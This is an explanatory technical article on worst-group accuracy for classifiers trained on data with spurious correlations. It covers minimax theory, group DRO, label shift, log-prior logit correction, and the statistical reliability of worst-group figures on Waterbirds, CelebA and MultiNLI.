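$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{Acc}_q(f)\ \le\ V(q)$$

so the highest achievable WGA can't exceed the lowest value of $V$. This alone is useful, since it means that the best accuracy any classifier can reach on a balanced test set is a ceiling on WGA. Among A, B and C, that ceiling is 87%.

Under the conditions of von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two orders of play lead to the same result. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures* states the theorem for two players who each have finitely many options. In that case, a least favourable distribution and a minimax rule (the rule whose worst case is best) both exist, and the minimax rule is also an optimal reply to the least favourable distribution. For WGA, this means that some classifier with the highest possible WGA is also the most accurate classifier for the least favourable mixture.

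With A, B and C, the best achievable accuracy $V$ falls from 99% when the small group is absent to 84% when its share reaches 68.75%, and then stays at 84%. Every mixture with at least that share is least favourable. This minimum is C's WGA, which it must equal by the theorem.

The theorem allows the statistician to randomise. Without randomisation, the best achievable WGA can be lower than the best accuracy under the least favourable mixture. Suppose the only options were A and its mirror image, which gets 60% of the large group and 99% of the small one right. Under the least favourable mixture, 50:50, each is 79.5% accurate but has a WGA of only 60%. Tossing a coin for every case to decide which of the two to use gives an expected accuracy of 79.5% in both groups, which closes the gap.

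Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, work out an example with a continuous range of classifiers. They study how many examples of each class to keep in data pruning, the removal of less useful training examples. The example has two classes, which are also the groups, and each input is a single number. Inputs from class 0 follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, and inputs from class 1 follow one centred on 1 with a spread of 1. The classifier assigns every input above a threshold to class 1.

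If the classes are equally common, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is about −0.17. It misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1, because the more widely spread class extends further across the boundary. The threshold with the best worst-class accuracy is lower, at about −0.33, where both errors are 9.1%. Writing $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ for the spreads and $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ for the class shares, Vysogorets and colleagues show that minimising the average error leads to this second threshold when

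$$\frac{\phi_0}{\phi_1}=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

In the example, that means one third of the data from class 0 and two thirds from class 1.

| Class shares used to choose the threshold | Error on class 0 | Error on class 1 | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half, one half | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| One third, two thirds | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The second row gives the least favourable mixture for threshold classifiers. The best threshold for this mixture has an error rate of 9.1%. That threshold has the same error rate in both classes, so its error rate is 9.1% under every mixture, and no other mixture can be harder. The harder class has the larger share in the least favourable mixture, and the shares are equal only if the two classes have equal spreads.

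There is no general reason to expect the least favourable mixture to be uniform, or even to have a simple formula. *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* (2016) calls the least favourable distributions for estimating probabilities from counts "not elegant" and has to find them numerically. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses the fact that, in its setting, the best achievable error is a concave function of the distribution, so there are no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. The same is true of group proportions, because $V(q)$ is the maximum of a set of straight lines.

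The least favourable mixture is also not a forecast, so a developer who picks classifier C need not believe that the small group makes up 68.75% of any real population. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution* points out that, in practice, people usually look for the decision that protects them against the largest loss and aren't guided by the distribution itself.

### Convex losses, and a counterexample

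Training adds a complication because it adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, rather than choosing from a list of finished classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues asked whether ordinary training with suitable weights on the data could always reproduce the result of worst-group training (group DRO). If it could, anyone who knew the right weights wouldn't need group DRO.

Their Proposition 1 says that such weights exist when the loss is convex. A function is convex if a straight line drawn between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. The proposition assumes that:

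- the loss on every data point is a continuous and convex function of the model's parameters $\theta$;
- the set of allowed parameters and the set of allowed test distributions are both convex (any blend of two members is also a member) and compact (closed and bounded).

Then any $\theta^*$ that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the average loss on some distribution $Q^*$ in the allowed set.

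The proof is the game again. The expected loss $h(\theta,Q)$ is convex in the parameters and linear in the distribution. Together with compactness, this makes the order of play irrelevant:

$$\max_Q \min_\theta h(\theta,Q)=\min_\theta \max_Q h(\theta,Q)$$

The worst-group solution $\theta^*$ and the least favourable distribution $Q^*$ therefore form a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In particular, $\theta^*$ minimises the loss on $Q^*$.

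Under the proposition, $Q^*$ need not be uniform, and $\theta^*$ may be only one of several best models for $Q^*$. For example, when the small group makes up exactly 68.75% of the data, B and C are both 84% accurate, so a developer who found a least favourable mixture and trained for it could still end up with B and a WGA of 79%. The proposition also assumes a convex loss, whereas accuracy jumps whenever an answer changes from wrong to right. Convexity isn't necessary, though, since the threshold example has a suitable mixture even though its error rate isn't a convex function of the threshold.

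Without convexity, there may be no mixture for which minimizing the average loss also minimizes the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a model with a single parameter between 0 and 1. The lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6. But for any weighting of the two points, the weighted average loss is lowest at one of two other parameter values, both of which have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

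The same thing can happen with accuracies. A third classifier that gets 70% of each group right has a higher WGA than A and its mirror image, which each have 60%. Yet for every mixture of the groups, either A or its mirror image is at least 79.5% accurate, so the third classifier is never the best choice. This can't happen with a convex loss, because taking a weighted average of two models' parameters gives a model whose loss in each group is no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. Averaging the parameters of A and its mirror image would then give a model at least as good as choosing between them by coin toss.

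Proposition 1 doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses are non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that there may be no weights that make ordinary training robust, and that finding them, if they exist, would be no easier than group DRO. They regard common choices as heuristics, including weighting each group by the inverse of its size, which targets a uniform mixture.

Słowik and Bottou are more optimistic about mixtures in general. They prove that, if the losses are differentiable, every local solution of the worst-group problem is a stationary point (a point where the slope is zero) of the average loss on some mixture. But they also construct a case in which this point is a local maximum of the mixture's loss, so ordinary training would move away from it. They consider this unlikely in large networks, where earlier measurements found the loss surface nearly flat in most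 directions, and they see little practical difference between efficient worst-group training and ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture. That part of their argument rests on observation, not proof. It also doesn't support the uniform mixture in particular, since the well-chosen mixture may be far from uniform.

They also prove a result in the other direction, that any local minimum of the average loss on a mixture also solves a worst-group problem in which an allowance is subtracted from each group's loss before the groups are compared. The allowance is the group's loss at that minimum. B, the best of the three classifiers on a balanced test set, has errors of 5% on the large group and 21% on the small group. With these as the allowances, B's adjusted errors are both zero. A's larger adjusted error is 19 points, for the small group, and C's is 11 points, for the large group, so B has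 the lowest adjusted worst-group error. Choosing by group-balanced accuracy in this case is like choosing by WGA after deciding that the small group's error may be 16 points higher than the large group's. Słowik and Bottou see the choice of allowances as a decision about what results are acceptable, which can't be settled mathematically.

### When the uniform mixture is enough

Under some conditions, the best classifier for a balanced test set also has the highest possible WGA. The simplest condition is that it is equally accurate in every group, so its balanced error equals its worst-group error. A classifier's balanced error is never larger than its worst-group error, so any rival with a lower worst-group error would also have a lower balanced error, and the first classifier would not be the best on balanced data. This is a case of the old result in decision theory that an optimal rule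 with the same risk in every state is minimax.

Another condition is that one classifier achieves the best possible accuracy in every group at once. Such a classifier is optimal for the uniform mixture and for every other mixture, and it also has the highest WGA. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to fit every example are an extreme case, though only on the training data.

Even without either condition, the worst-group error of the balanced optimum is at most $m$ times the lowest achievable worst-group error. Its worst-group error is at most $m$ times its balanced error, and its balanced error is no higher than that of the classifier with the best WGA. That classifier's balanced error is no higher than its worst-group error. With four groups, if the lowest achievable worst-group error is 5%, the best classifier for a balanced test set has a worst-group error of at most 20%.

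*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) describes a condition on how data with spurious correlations arise, using the term "purely spurious", which it credits to Veitch and colleagues (2021). An association between label $y$ and attribute $a$ is purely spurious if the input $x$ contains some part or summary $e(x)$ that meets two requirements. The rest of the input must give no further information about the label once $e(x)$ and $a$ are known, and $e(x)$ must have the same distribution for every value of $a$ among examples with the same label. Intuitively, what the label contributes to the input can be separated from what the attribute contributes. Waterbirds probably comes close by construction, since a bird's pixels are the same whichever background the researchers pasted it onto.

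Now suppose that label and attribute are also independent in the training data, which makes the distribution decorrelated. The attribute then says nothing about the label, and the probability of a label given the input depends only on $e(x)$ and the class frequencies:

$$P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid e(x))\ \propto\ P(e(x)\mid y)\,P(y)$$

The best classifier therefore uses $e(x)$ alone. Since $e(x)$ has the same distribution for all examples of a class, the classifier has the same error on waterbirds over land as on waterbirds over water, and likewise for landbirds, so its risk is equal across attribute values. The best classifier would be the same whether half the images or a tenth had a water background, as long as background and label were independent. A uniform mixture of the groups meets this condition, but so can a distribution with groups of unequal size.

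Equal errors across the groups within each class don't guarantee the highest WGA, as Sun and colleagues warn. They conclude only that the spurious correlation isn't what makes the worst group the worst. One class may be harder than the other. In the example of the two bell curves, adding an irrelevant background to every input creates four groups. The association is purely spurious, but the best threshold for a uniform mixture gives group errors of 4.8%, 4.8%, 12.1% and 12.1%. The highest WGA still requires the harder class to make up two thirds of the data. The uniform mixture is sufficient if the association is purely spurious and the best classifier for equally common classes has the same error on each class.

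When the effects of the label and the attribute on the input can't be separated, balance may not help the worst group at all. Sun and colleagues mention a one-bit input that is 0 if the label and the attribute are both 0, and 1 otherwise. An input of 0 always means that the label is 0. In a uniform mixture of the four groups, an input of 1 comes from three equally common groups, two of which have the label 1, so the best guess is 1. This classifier is always right in three groups and always wrong in the fourth, where the label is 0 and the attribute is 1, so its group-balanced accuracy is 75% and its WGA is zero. Guessing at random whenever the input is 1 lowers the group-balanced accuracy to 62.5% but raises WGA to 50%. No classifier can do better on WGA here, because the fourth group's inputs are identical to those of two groups with the opposite label.

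Sun and colleagues think pure spuriousness is common, at least in this field's benchmarks, because training on balanced data has worked well there. Their own results from networks trained on equal-sized groups fit that view on Waterbirds, where all four group accuracies were between 89.0% and 91.4%. The results fit less well on MultiNLI, where accuracy on one of the three labels was 69.6% for one attribute value and 82.9% for the other.

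## How does imbalance in the training data become a shift between training and test?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, so a large group counts for more than a small one. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{g} p_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

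Group-balanced accuracy replaces the shares $p_g$ with equal weights. On the Waterbirds training images, this would make each of the 56 waterbirds on land count about 21 times as much as in the plain average, and each of the 3,498 landbirds on land about a third as much. The evaluator then judges the network by weights that training did not use.

A shift can arise even if the training and test data come from the same source. *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (Tian, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of "label prior shift", where the prior is the share of each class before anyone looks at the input. In an explicit shift, the class proportions differ between the training and test sets. In an implicit shift, both sets have the same unequal proportions, but the evaluator uses a score that weights all classes equally. One example is semantic segmentation, which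 assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Pedestrians and poles fill few pixels in both training and test images, but people tend to report the unweighted mean of the class accuracies because pedestrians matter more than their pixel count suggests. Reporting this mean amounts to testing on data where all classes are equally common, just as reporting group-balanced accuracy amounts to testing on equally common groups.

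Implicit shifts also occur with groups that combine label and attribute. Sun and colleagues compare the share of the largest group in the training and test sets of CelebA and MultiNLI and find no significant shift. The shift on these two tasks is therefore mostly implicit, but ordinary training still had a WGA of only 41.1% on CelebA in 2019. Waterbirds also has an explicit shift, since birds on the "wrong" background are much more common in its test set than in its training set. The implicit shift under WGA has no fixed target mixture because the worst group varies between classifiers.

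### What stays the same when the proportions change

Whether a change in proportions alters the best classifier depends on what stays the same. Under **label shift**, the groups are the classes, and their proportions $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays fixed. For example, flu may cause the same symptoms all year but be more common in winter. A patient with ambiguous symptoms is then more likely to have flu in January than in July, and a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible should take the month into account.

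Spurious correlations break this assumption. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so

$$p(x\mid \text{waterbird}) = 0.95\,p(x\mid \text{waterbird, water}) + 0.05\,p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land})$$

If half the waterbirds in the test set are on land, the weights 0.95 and 0.05 change, and so does the distribution of waterbird images. Sun and colleagues therefore treat each pair of label and attribute as a single label and assume only that $p(x\mid y,a)$ is fixed. They call this **expanded label shift**. They give a change of hospital as a possible cause. The new hospital's patients may have a different mix of diseases and demographics, but an X-ray of a woman with a given disease would look the same.

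Under **group-covariate shift**, the groups contain different inputs, but $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, is the same in every group. The ideal classifier picks the most probable label for each input, so it is the same for all group proportions. Imbalance can do harm only if the model is too limited to represent this classifier or there is too little data to learn it.

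A model too limited to fit both groups can end up favouring the larger one. Suppose each input is a number. In group 1, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" above 0.5. In group 2, they lie between 2 and 3, and the label is "yes" below 2.5. A rule that answers "yes" between 0.5 and 2.5 is always right, whatever the groups' proportions. But a model restricted to one threshold can't fit both groups. Answering "yes" above 0.5 gets all of group 1 and half of group 2 right, and answering "yes" below 2.5 does the reverse. Ordinary training produces the rule that suits the larger group. Something similar happened when Sagawa and colleagues penalised large network weights so strongly that ordinary training could no longer fit every Waterbirds image. Average accuracy on the training images fell only from 100% to 97.6%, but WGA on the same images fell to 35.7%.

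The other problem, too little data, affects flexible models as well. Chatterji and colleagues measure how much two groups' input distributions overlap, from 0 (no inputs in common) to 1 (identical distributions). They prove that when the overlap is small, the excess error has the same kind of worst-case limit as under label shift, one that depends only on the number of minority examples. This is because majority examples then provide little information about the region where minority inputs fall. Under label shift, the limit exists because even a learner with unlimited majority examples wouldn't know which class a given input is more typical of.

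Chatterji and colleagues list Waterbirds as a case of group-covariate shift, while Sun and colleagues apply expanded label shift to it. The two views are compatible if the photographs are clear. A gull is recognisable on any background, so the label is practically certain given the whole image, and $p(y\mid x)$ doesn't change. But a network reduces the image to a limited set of features, which may leave the type of bird in doubt. For a fixed network, the distribution of these features within each group stays the same if the images do, but the probability of "waterbird" given the features changes with the group proportions. The best prediction from the features can therefore depend on the proportions even when the best prediction from the whole image does not.

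### Correcting the probabilities with Bayes' rule

When $p(x\mid y,a)$ is fixed, a short calculation converts probabilities for the training proportions into probabilities for any others. Let $g$ stand for a pair of label and attribute, $p_g$ for its share of the training data and $q_g$ for its share of the target distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a training input $x$ belongs to group $g$ is

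$$P_{\text{train}}(g\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid g)\,p_g}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every group. Dividing both sides by $p_g$ therefore leaves a quantity proportional to $P(x\mid g)$, which doesn't depend on the group proportions. Multiplying by the target share gives

$$P_{\text{target}}(g\mid x)\ \propto\ P_{\text{train}}(g\mid x)\,\frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

The developer rescales these numbers to add up to 1, then sums them over the attribute values to get a probability for each label. None of this requires retraining. A developer who doesn't know the target proportions has to assume them or, as Sun and colleagues do, estimate them from unlabelled test inputs.

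Tian and colleagues, who use classes as the groups, credit the formula to Saerens and colleagues (2002). They prove that if the training probabilities are exactly right, the corrected classifier has the lowest possible error on the target distribution.

### Two meanings of "balanced"

Waterbirds shows how much the choice of target matters. An image with a water background might show a bird that looks more like a landbird, in the sense that such images are three times as common among landbirds on water as among waterbirds on water.

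On water, the training set has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. A waterbird is 19 times as likely as a landbird to appear on water (95% against 5%), which raises the ratio, but landbirds are 3.3 times as common overall, which lowers it. Dividing 19 by 3.3 gives the ratio of about 5.7.

| Distribution | Bird's appearance | Background | Class frequencies | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
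| Training proportions | 3 to 1 for landbird | 19 to 1 for waterbird | 3.3 to 1 for landbird | 1.9 to 1 for waterbird |
| Uniform mixture | 3 to 1 for landbird | none | none | 3 to 1 for landbird |
| Decorrelated distribution | 3 to 1 for landbird | none | 3.3 to 1 for landbird | 9.9 to 1 for landbird |

A classifier that is optimal for the training proportions predicts "waterbird", despite the evidence from the bird itself. Most such images in the training distribution do show waterbirds, so the prediction is reasonable there, but it becomes a mistake when the proportions change.

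The last two rows are "balanced" in different senses. In the uniform mixture, all four groups are equally common. In the decorrelated distribution, label and attribute are independent but keep their own frequencies. Sun and colleagues call this second distribution balanced. For Waterbirds, it would consist of 56.9% landbirds on land, 19.9% landbirds on water, 17.2% waterbirds on land and 6.0% waterbirds on water. The two distributions are the same only if the two classes are equally common and the two attribute values are too.

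Both give the answer "landbird" for the image above, but they disagree about an image on land in which the bird's appearance favours waterbird by 3 to 1. The training proportions still favour landbird by about 21 to 1, because landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by more than 62 to 1. The uniform mixture favours waterbird by 3 to 1. The decorrelated distribution favours landbird by only 1.1 to 1, because landbirds are more common overall.

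Yang and colleagues split the probability of a label into three factors: the evidence from the object's own features, the attribute and the class frequency. Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance distort the attribute factor, and class imbalance distorts the class factor. They find all three problems in Waterbirds. Decorrelating the data removes only the spurious correlation, while a uniform mixture also removes the two imbalances. They list spurious correlation and class imbalance for CelebA but only attribute imbalance for MultiNLI, even though other papers routinely use MultiNLI to study spurious correlations.

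A developer who expects the link between bird and background to disappear, but landbirds to remain more common, should use the decorrelated distribution as the target. The best classifier for that distribution ignores the background and predicts "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance is more than 3.3 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A developer who wants the highest group-balanced accuracy should use the uniform mixture, which lowers that threshold to 1. The higher threshold makes the classifier miss more waterbirds on both backgrounds, which would tend to reduce WGA if waterbirds are already the harder class.

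### Subtracting the log group prior

The proof that the uniform correction maximises group-balanced accuracy takes only a few lines. Let $y_g$ be the label of group $g$ and $m$ the number of groups. Group-balanced accuracy is the mean probability of a correct answer across the groups:

$$\mathrm{Bal}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_g\int \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y_g]\,P(x\mid g)\,dx$$

Using Bayes' rule to replace $P(x\mid g)$ gives

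$$\mathrm{Bal}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\int P_{\text{train}}(x)\sum_g \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y_g]\,\frac{P_{\text{train}}(g\mid x)}{p_g}\,dx$$

For each input, the classifier picks one label, and only the groups with that label contribute to the inner sum. The best choice is therefore the label with the largest total:

$$f^*(x)=\arg\max_y\sum_a\frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,a\mid x)}{p_{y,a}}$$

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, prove this rule and then simplify it for inputs that show their attribute unambiguously, as an image with an obvious water background does. Only one attribute value $a_x$ is then possible, so the sum has a single term for each label. A network normally produces a raw score, or logit, $f_y(x)$ for every class, and the class probabilities are proportional to $\exp(f_y(x))$. Dividing a probability by $p_{y,a_x}$ is the same as subtracting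 a logarithm from the logit, so the best label is

$$\arg\max_y\ \bigl(f_y(x)-\ln p_{y,a_x}\bigr)$$

A developer can subtract this log group prior after training or build the correction into training. In the second case, the training loss uses $f_y(x)+\ln p_{y,a_x}$ in place of the plain logit $f_y(x)$. The added term accounts for the group proportions, so the network's logits don't have to, and the developer drops the term when using the network. During training, rarer combinations of bird and background need a larger margin. For a waterbird on land, the plain logit for "waterbird" has to exceed the one for "landbird" by $\ln(3498/56)\approx 4.1$ before its adjusted logit is the higher of the two. For a landbird on water, the required lead is only about 1.7.

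A decorrelated target requires a different offset. Sun and colleagues give it as

$$\ln\frac{p_{y,a}}{p_y\,p_a}$$

where $p_y$ and $p_a$ are the overall shares of the label and the attribute value. This offset removes the association between label and attribute but leaves the class frequencies in place.

### Results of logit correction

Liu and colleagues wanted to use the correction without attribute labels, so they trained two networks together. The first has a loss that emphasises examples that are already easy for it, which pushes it towards the shortcut. Its predictions estimate the attribute, and their averages estimate the group proportions. The second network trains with the resulting offsets and on blends of minority and majority images of the same class, a technique called Group MixUp.

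On coloured digits with a minority-to-majority ratio of 0.5%, group-balanced accuracy rose from 35.2% with ordinary training to 71.3%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 65.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, compared with 62.9% and 46.9% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which used the true attribute labels, scored slightly higher, at 91.4% and 88.9%.

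Logit correction and Group MixUp both contribute to the gain. The team tested them separately on face photographs, where the task is to tell young people from old and gender is the attribute. Accuracy on the minority group was 56.9% with neither method, 63.2% with Group MixUp alone, 66.5% with logit correction alone and 69.7% with both.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, use the same idea to adapt CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. They leave CLIP unchanged and train a small linear classifier on the image features it produces. With the smaller version of CLIP, the final classifier has 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with about 25.6 million in the network underneath. The method has three steps:

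1. **Project.** From the image features, remove the directions that match CLIP's text features for the class names, and train a classifier on what is left. With most of the class information gone, this classifier has to rely on the background or other shortcuts.
2. **Probe.** Treat the training images that this biased classifier gets wrong as the minority within their class. Train a second classifier to predict these inferred groups, with the log group prior as an offset.
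3. **Aggregate.** Add up the weights of all groups with the same label, which turns the group classifier into a class classifier.

The results below are for the smaller version of CLIP. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds.

| Training of the linear classifier | WGA on Waterbirds | WGA on CelebA | WGA on MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
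| Inferred groups, no prior correction | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Inferred groups with prior correction | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True groups with prior correction | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in the prior correction, which adds 29.9 points on Waterbirds and 61.7 on CelebA. The full method had the highest WGA among methods without group labels in five of six comparisons across these three tasks and two versions of CLIP. The exception was Waterbirds with the larger CLIP, where it reached 87.2% and another method reached 88.2%.

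The theory behind the third step has a gap. The exact rule adds the corrected group probabilities for each label, but Zhu and colleagues add their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Their proof treats the two rules as equivalent, but in general they are not. Suppose the corrected probabilities are 50% and 1% for the two groups of one class, and 25% and 24% for the two groups of the other. The first class has the larger sum (51% against 49%), but the second has the larger product (6% against 0.5%). Adding the logits allows the method to merge the weights in advance. The two rules agree if the evidence about the label is separate from the evidence about the attribute, so that each group's likelihood is one factor for the label times one for the attribute. That is roughly true of a bird pasted onto a background, and the results suggest that the shortcut does little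 harm on these benchmarks.

### When the correction is too strong or too weak

The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. In practice they are estimates, and Tian and colleagues warn that the full correction can overshoot or undershoot. They add an exponent $\lambda$, which they tune on validation data:

$$P_{\text{final}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q_y}{p_y}\right)^{\lambda}$$

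Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and $\lambda=1$ applies the full correction. For the Waterbirds image on water, with the uniform mixture as the target, $\lambda=0.5$ would give odds of about 1.25 to 1 for landbird instead of 3 to 1.

The best value ranged from 0.7 to 2.1 for networks with ordinary training on deliberately unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For segmenting street scenes it was only 0.2, because stronger corrections made the program detect small objects where there were none. That mild correction still raised mean class accuracy from 88.6% to 94.9%.

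Zhu and colleagues tuned a similar factor, and their best values for WGA were 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on MetaShift. They take this as support for their theory, which predicts a value of 1. However, that prediction is for group-balanced accuracy, and the highest WGA could require a different value. Still, leaving the factor at 1 lowered WGA by at most 1.6 points.

Overconfidence is one reason the correction can fail. If a network has memorised its training data, it may give odds of a million to one for "waterbird" on an image where 2 to 1 would be justified. Dividing by 5.7 still leaves odds of more than 170,000 to one, so the answer doesn't change. Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the network's outputs on held-out data before applying the correction, so that answers given a probability of 70% are right closer to 70% of the time. They report that this step is important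 for good results.

### What equal proportions leave unsolved

The prior correction changes how a classifier weighs its evidence, but it can't make the classifier use evidence it never learned to use. The 2019 networks that fitted every training image had close to the lowest possible training loss for any group proportions, but they still did badly on new images from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the networks generalising better on some groups than on others. Even with group DRO and a strong weight penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group.

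Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, explain how a shortage of examples can itself create a shortcut. If a yes-or-no feature is unrelated to the class and present in half of all cases, the probability that it takes the same value in all $n$ examples of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$. With ten examples, this is 1 in 512, so about 20 out of 10,000 irrelevant features would match by chance, and a model could mistake any of them for a defining feature of the class. Examples of the other class can show that the match is a coincidence, because about half of them would share the same value.

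One experiment tested the effect of adding majority examples, using tissue images from several hospitals. The rare class had 100 images, 90% of them with a particular hospital marker that appeared in 10% of the common class. Each training batch contained equal numbers of the two classes, so adding different majority images did not change the class weights in training. Group-balanced accuracy was lowest when the common class also had 100 images. It rose when the common class was moderately larger and fell again when it was 30 times as large. Even with equal class sizes, the groups were unbalanced because the hospital marker remained correlated with the class.

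Even with plenty of data and equally large groups, one group can be harder than the others, as the more widely spread class was in the example of the two bell curves. Sun and colleagues trained networks on subsets with equal numbers from every group and still found WGA lower than average accuracy on all four tasks. On CelebA, WGA was 87.1% and average accuracy was 93.4%. On MultiNLI, they were 67.9% and 72.2%. They tuned the networks separately for each measure, so the differences are not exact gaps within a single network. But since every group had the same weight in training, a shift in proportions can't explain the worst group's low score.

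## Are the standard test sets balanced, and how reliable are their worst-group figures?

None of the three tasks from 2019 has a test set with equally large groups. Waterbirds comes closest. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on land and half on water in both the test set and the validation set, which developers use to compare settings and decide when to stop training. They did not balance the class sizes, so landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. The usual count for the test set is 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background.

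The team could set the group proportions in the Waterbirds test set only because it made the images itself. It could not create more photos of blond men for CelebA, so that test set follows the collection's official split and keeps the natural skew. MultiNLI's official test set sits behind an online leaderboard that gives no results by group, so the team merged the public portions, shuffled them and kept 30% for testing. A random shuffle preserves the skew, but the 30% share puts about 900 pairs in the smallest group, compared with about 150 under the standard 5% share.

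| Test set | Label and attribute | Share of the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Independent | 11% |
| CelebA | Correlated, as in training | About 1% |
| MultiNLI | Correlated, as in training | About 0.7% |

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) does not rely on balanced test sets either. In one of its tasks, a model classifies land use from satellite images. The model's accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and the lower number is the headline figure, regardless of how many images each region has.

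An evaluator who knows the groups can compute WGA or group-balanced accuracy on any test set that contains enough examples of each. The test set's composition affects overall accuracy and how precisely the evaluator can measure accuracy on each group.

### Four scores for one classifier

Take an invented Waterbirds classifier with these accuracies:

| Group | Accuracy | Training images | Test images |
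|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 80% | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 60% | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 1,057 | 642 |

The model's average accuracy is 96.9% when groups are weighted by their training proportions, and 86.8% on the pooled test set, where every image counts equally. Its group-balanced accuracy is 83.5%, and its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

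Sagawa and colleagues report the first of these averages. With the pooled figure, a drop from training to test could come from poor generalisation or from the larger share of birds on the "wrong" background. That larger share alone can have a large effect. The background-only rule scores 95.0% with training weights and 50% on the pooled test set, though it makes the same kinds of mistakes in both cases.

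The same classifier's average accuracy on Waterbirds can differ by ten points between papers if one weights the groups by their training proportions and the other pools the test images. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the two calculations give nearly the same result because the test sets have roughly the same group proportions as the training sets.

The pooled Waterbirds test set also differs from the decorrelated distribution that keeps the training frequencies. That distribution would have land backgrounds in 74% of images instead of 50%, and the invented classifier would score 88.3% on it.

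### How much a single figure can move by chance

A group accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent examples of that group, the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For CelebA, the reported percentages reveal $n$. Every worst-group test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues give for it is a whole number of 180ths: ordinary training's 41.1% is 74 out of 180, and group DRO's best score of 88.9% is 160 out of 180. The standard error of the second figure is then

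$$\sqrt{\frac{0.889\times 0.111}{180}}\approx 2.3\ \text{points}$$

which matches the one they print. A rough 95% range runs from 84% to 93.5%.

Each photograph in CelebA's worst group changes its accuracy by 0.56 points, so small gains on CelebA depend on very few photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues tried a version of group DRO that puts more emphasis on fitting small groups, CelebA WGA rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two photographs. The same change added 5.9 points on Waterbirds, which is 38 of 642 birds and much harder to attribute to chance. In the results described earlier, logit correction and group DRO differ by 0.8 points on CelebA, which is also one or two photographs.

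Comparing two classifiers on the same images is somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest, because both are tested on the same hard cases. But using that extra precision requires knowing which images each classifier got wrong, and papers seldom report this.

The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds so that accuracy on the smaller groups can be measured more precisely. If the test set were as skewed as the training set, only about 64 of its waterbirds would be on land. At a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error for that group would then be 6.1 percentage points instead of 1.9.

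A standard error reflects how precisely a test set measures one trained network, but it doesn't cover variation between training runs. The two ResNet-50 networks with identical Waterbirds averages have WGAs of 60.0% and 72.6%, a far larger difference than the choice of test images could plausibly explain.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

WGA is also the minimum of several noisy estimates, so unlike a single group's accuracy, it tends to reflect an estimate that came out low by chance.

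Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups, and the test set has 100 examples of each. Every estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Some will come out above 90% and some below, and the evaluator reports the lowest. For four independent estimates with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the lowest is on average 1.03 standard errors below the common mean:

$$90\% - 1.03\times 3\ \text{points}\approx 86.9\%$$

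The true WGA is 90%, but the expected reported figure is about 87%. With 16 separate groups of the same size, it would be a little under 85%. In general, writing $\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_g$ for the estimate in group $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_g \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_g\Bigr]\ \le\ \min_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_g\bigr]=\mathrm{WGA}$$

because the minimum can never exceed the estimate for the group that is truly worst.

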